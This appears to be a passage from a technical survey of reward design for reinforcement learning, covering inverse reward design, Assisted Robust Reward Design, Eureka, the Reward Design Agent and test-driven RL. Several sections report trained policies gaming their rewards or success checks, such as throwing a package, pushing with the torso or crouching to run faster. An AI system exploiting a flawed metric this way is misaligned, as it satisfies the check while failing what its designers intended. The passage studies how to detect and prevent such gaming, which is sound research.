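| Around the lava, 8 steps | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The robot goes around, although nobody told it to avoid lava. The method also helped in another test, where the written reward relied on a proxy. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during design but different readings later, and the reward used only one of them. A robot that followed the reward literally went to cells where one sensor's reading matched the target, while the cautious robot went to a target that matched on both sensors.

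The experiments used small grids and rewards that were weighted sums. The method worked reliably when the robot had a direct indicator for each terrain, but did worse when a classifier forced every cell, including lava, into one of the known categories. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid new things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The inference requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in a complex simulator.

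The same reasoning helps in checking a test set by hand. If no pedestrian appears in any episode, any weight on hitting pedestrians will pass. The designer can list the quantities the simulator reports and mark those that never vary across the set. Each marked quantity that matters needs a new episode in which it varies.

### Searching for environments where the reward fails

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested using the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer questions. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a system that does this by choosing the next environment for the designer to look at. The designer writes a reward that works in the current environments, and the system estimates which true rewards are plausible. It then scores each candidate environment M by how much the designer's response should reduce the uncertainty:

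$$f(M) = H[w] - E\big[H[w \mid M]\big]$$

H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, given all the rewards the designer has written so far. Environments score highly when plausible rewards lead to different behaviour. For example, an empty road cannot distinguish a crash penalty of 15 from one of 1,000, but a narrow gap in traffic might, because the car could drive through under one penalty and wait under the other. The designer watches what the car does in the chosen environment, revises the reward if necessary, and repeats the process.

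He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, using a reward with six terms. With simulated designers, their method led to better behaviour in held-out environments than picking environments at random or the most crowded ones. Crowded scenes often repeated difficulties that earlier revisions had solved. In one environment the method chose, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

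Fourteen robotics experts then revised rewards over four rounds. In held-out environments, the rewards they wrote with this method led the car to break the fewest of seven rules, which included rules against collisions and leaving the road. Some of the failures the experts rated most serious, such as near-collisions, broke none of the rules, so a search for rule violations would have missed them.

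The experts all came from the researchers' own institution, and the driving task was simple enough for a planner to find the best trajectory quickly. The system has to solve a planning problem for every combination of plausible reward and candidate environment, so 500 rewards and 100 environments would produce 50,000 problems. He and Dragan say that training a policy by reinforcement learning for each one would be intractable. The method also searches only the kinds of environment the designer has described, so it would not find the pedestrian square if every candidate map contained only roads.

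### Eureka

A rival approach accepts the cost of training and uses it to choose the reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model, GPT-4, write the candidates. For each task, the system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code without the reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as Python code and exposes each term separately.
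3. The system trains a policy on each reward that runs, using Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can make training up to 1,000 times faster.
4. It measures each policy with a given task metric and keeps the best reward.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward, its score on the metric and the values of each term during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

The system goes through five rounds and repeats the whole search five times, for a total of 400 candidates per task. Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 tasks with ten types of robot. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first attempts, which shows that revision helped. When GPT-4 saw only the overall score and not the separate terms, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

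The comparison isn't entirely even. The human rewards were fixed, while Eureka searched through hundreds of candidates using the same learning algorithm it was tested on, so its rewards may be overfitted to that algorithm. The human rewards also had an advantage, because researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for them.

Eureka also needs a task metric that somebody else has written. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this metric may not match what people want. In one experiment, they trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with the usual speed metric and once with a person's written comments as feedback. The version trained with comments was slower (5.58 against 7.53), but 15 of 20 people preferred its more stable gait. All 20 compared the same two policies, so the result shows that a mismatch can occur but not how often.

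### Success without the intended behaviour

Later work found the same mismatch on longer tasks. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. A robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package instead, which counted as a success because the package reached the target.

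The Reward Design Agent (RDA) keeps Eureka's loop but changes how it evaluates the policies. GPT-5, which can interpret images, divides the instruction into subtasks and uses videos of each trained policy to score it on every subtask. RDA keeps the reward with the best average score, and GPT-5 revises the code using its notes on what went wrong.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. They measured success with each benchmark's own check. To measure alignment, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate how well videos of the behaviour matched the instruction, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

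| Tasks | Reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Tabletop | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tabletop | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Humanoid | Human-written | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| Humanoid | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, choosing rewards by success would have favoured Eureka, even though its policies followed the instructions less well than RDA's. RDA had a similar problem on the package task, where an early version delivered the package every time by leaning on it with the torso and had an alignment score of only 0.30. GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching the box and changed the code so that pushing it forward earned points only while both hands were in contact. Later revisions raised alignment to 0.68.

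The alignment scores need some caution. RDA selected rewards using one model's judgement of videos, and a similar model evaluated the results, so any error the two models share would favour RDA. There were also only four humanoid tasks. In the Gran Turismo study, a model judge agreed with human judges 63% of the time when it saw only videos and 74% when it also saw simulator data, close to the 79% agreement between people. That study used GPT-4.1, an older model that also produced the alignment scores here.

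A designer who has seen a robot push with its torso can script that behavior as a handcrafted episode. Comparing its return with that of a two-handed push would then take seconds, whereas RDA has to train a new policy for every revised reward.

### Tests in place of a written reward

The designer could also leave out the weighted sum and state only what a good episode must achieve. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) replaces the hand-written reward with two kinds of test on whole trajectories. Pass-fail tests define success. Graded tests, called indicative tests in the paper, return a number that helps the agent learn before it can pass.

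The method compares pairs of trajectories by a fixed sequence of rules:

1. If both pass every pass-fail test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass the same number, the method compares them on the test that trajectories have passed least often so far, then on the next hardest.
4. If they still tie, it compares their graded results, starting with the quantity that has improved least.

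The system learns a return for each trajectory from these comparisons, then divides that return into single-step rewards that an ordinary learning algorithm can use.

One of their examples is a simulated two-legged walker that should run fast with its body upright and its torso high. The standard reward for each step is

$$r = \frac{3 \times \text{stand} + \text{upright}}{4} \times \frac{5 \times \text{move} + 1}{6}$$

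where each term runs from 0 to 1. A walker that crouches slightly (stand = 0.8) but is upright and runs at full speed earns 0.85 per step. One that stands at full height but runs more slowly (move = 0.75) earns 0.79. If crouching helps the walker run faster, the reward favours crouching. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained on the standard reward did fail to keep its torso high enough. The agent trained on tests met all three requirements.

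Under the test-driven method, the two walkers in the calculation each fail one test. The better one is whichever passes the test that has been harder so far, so the priority shifts as the agent improves, and the designer doesn't have to choose weights.

Across several robot control tasks, the method matched or beat the standard rewards when the researchers used SAC, the algorithm they designed it around. It learned more slowly at first because it had to learn the reward as well. With another algorithm, PPO, it did much worse than the standard rewards on some tasks.

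In these experiments, people still wrote the tests by hand, using the terms of the existing rewards. A test can therefore be as flawed as a reward term. For example, an agent could pass a test on the height of a brick's underside by turning the brick over, as in the earlier stacking example. With this method, the designer doesn't have to choose weights but still has to decide what to measure. The learned reward is also a neural network that nobody can check by reading, so testing it on handcrafted episodes is especially useful.

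### When search by training makes sense

Training on a candidate reward shows whether an agent can learn from it, which an ordering test cannot show. A search like Eureka's is therefore a good way to choose shaping rewards when simulation takes little compute, if the task metric is sound. Lap time on an empty racetrack is close to a sound metric, as long as the simulator rejects shortcuts. The goal in the Gran Turismo study when racing against other cars was to win while "maintaining good sportsmanship", which is much harder to measure. The researchers point out that writing a task metric can be as difficult as writing a reward.

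A larger search is more likely to find a policy that exploits a weak metric. Suppose one candidate reward in 100 leads to such a policy, for instance one that throws the package, and that this policy gets the top score. A designer who tries five rewards has about a 5% chance of producing one. A search through 400 has a 98% chance, and it will then select that policy. The search log would show only a steadily improving score.

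Training time depends on the simulator. In the Gran Turismo study, the researchers cut the runs used for comparison from the usual ten days to two. Training five agents in each of four rounds would still take about 40 days if the runs were done one after another. When training is this slow, it makes sense to run the ordering tests on every candidate reward first and train only with those that pass.

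Human comments also improved the results. In each round of that study, one of the researchers watched the best agent and wrote comments for the language model. All ten searches with these comments ended with an agent that met the limits on collisions and time off the course. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten searches did.
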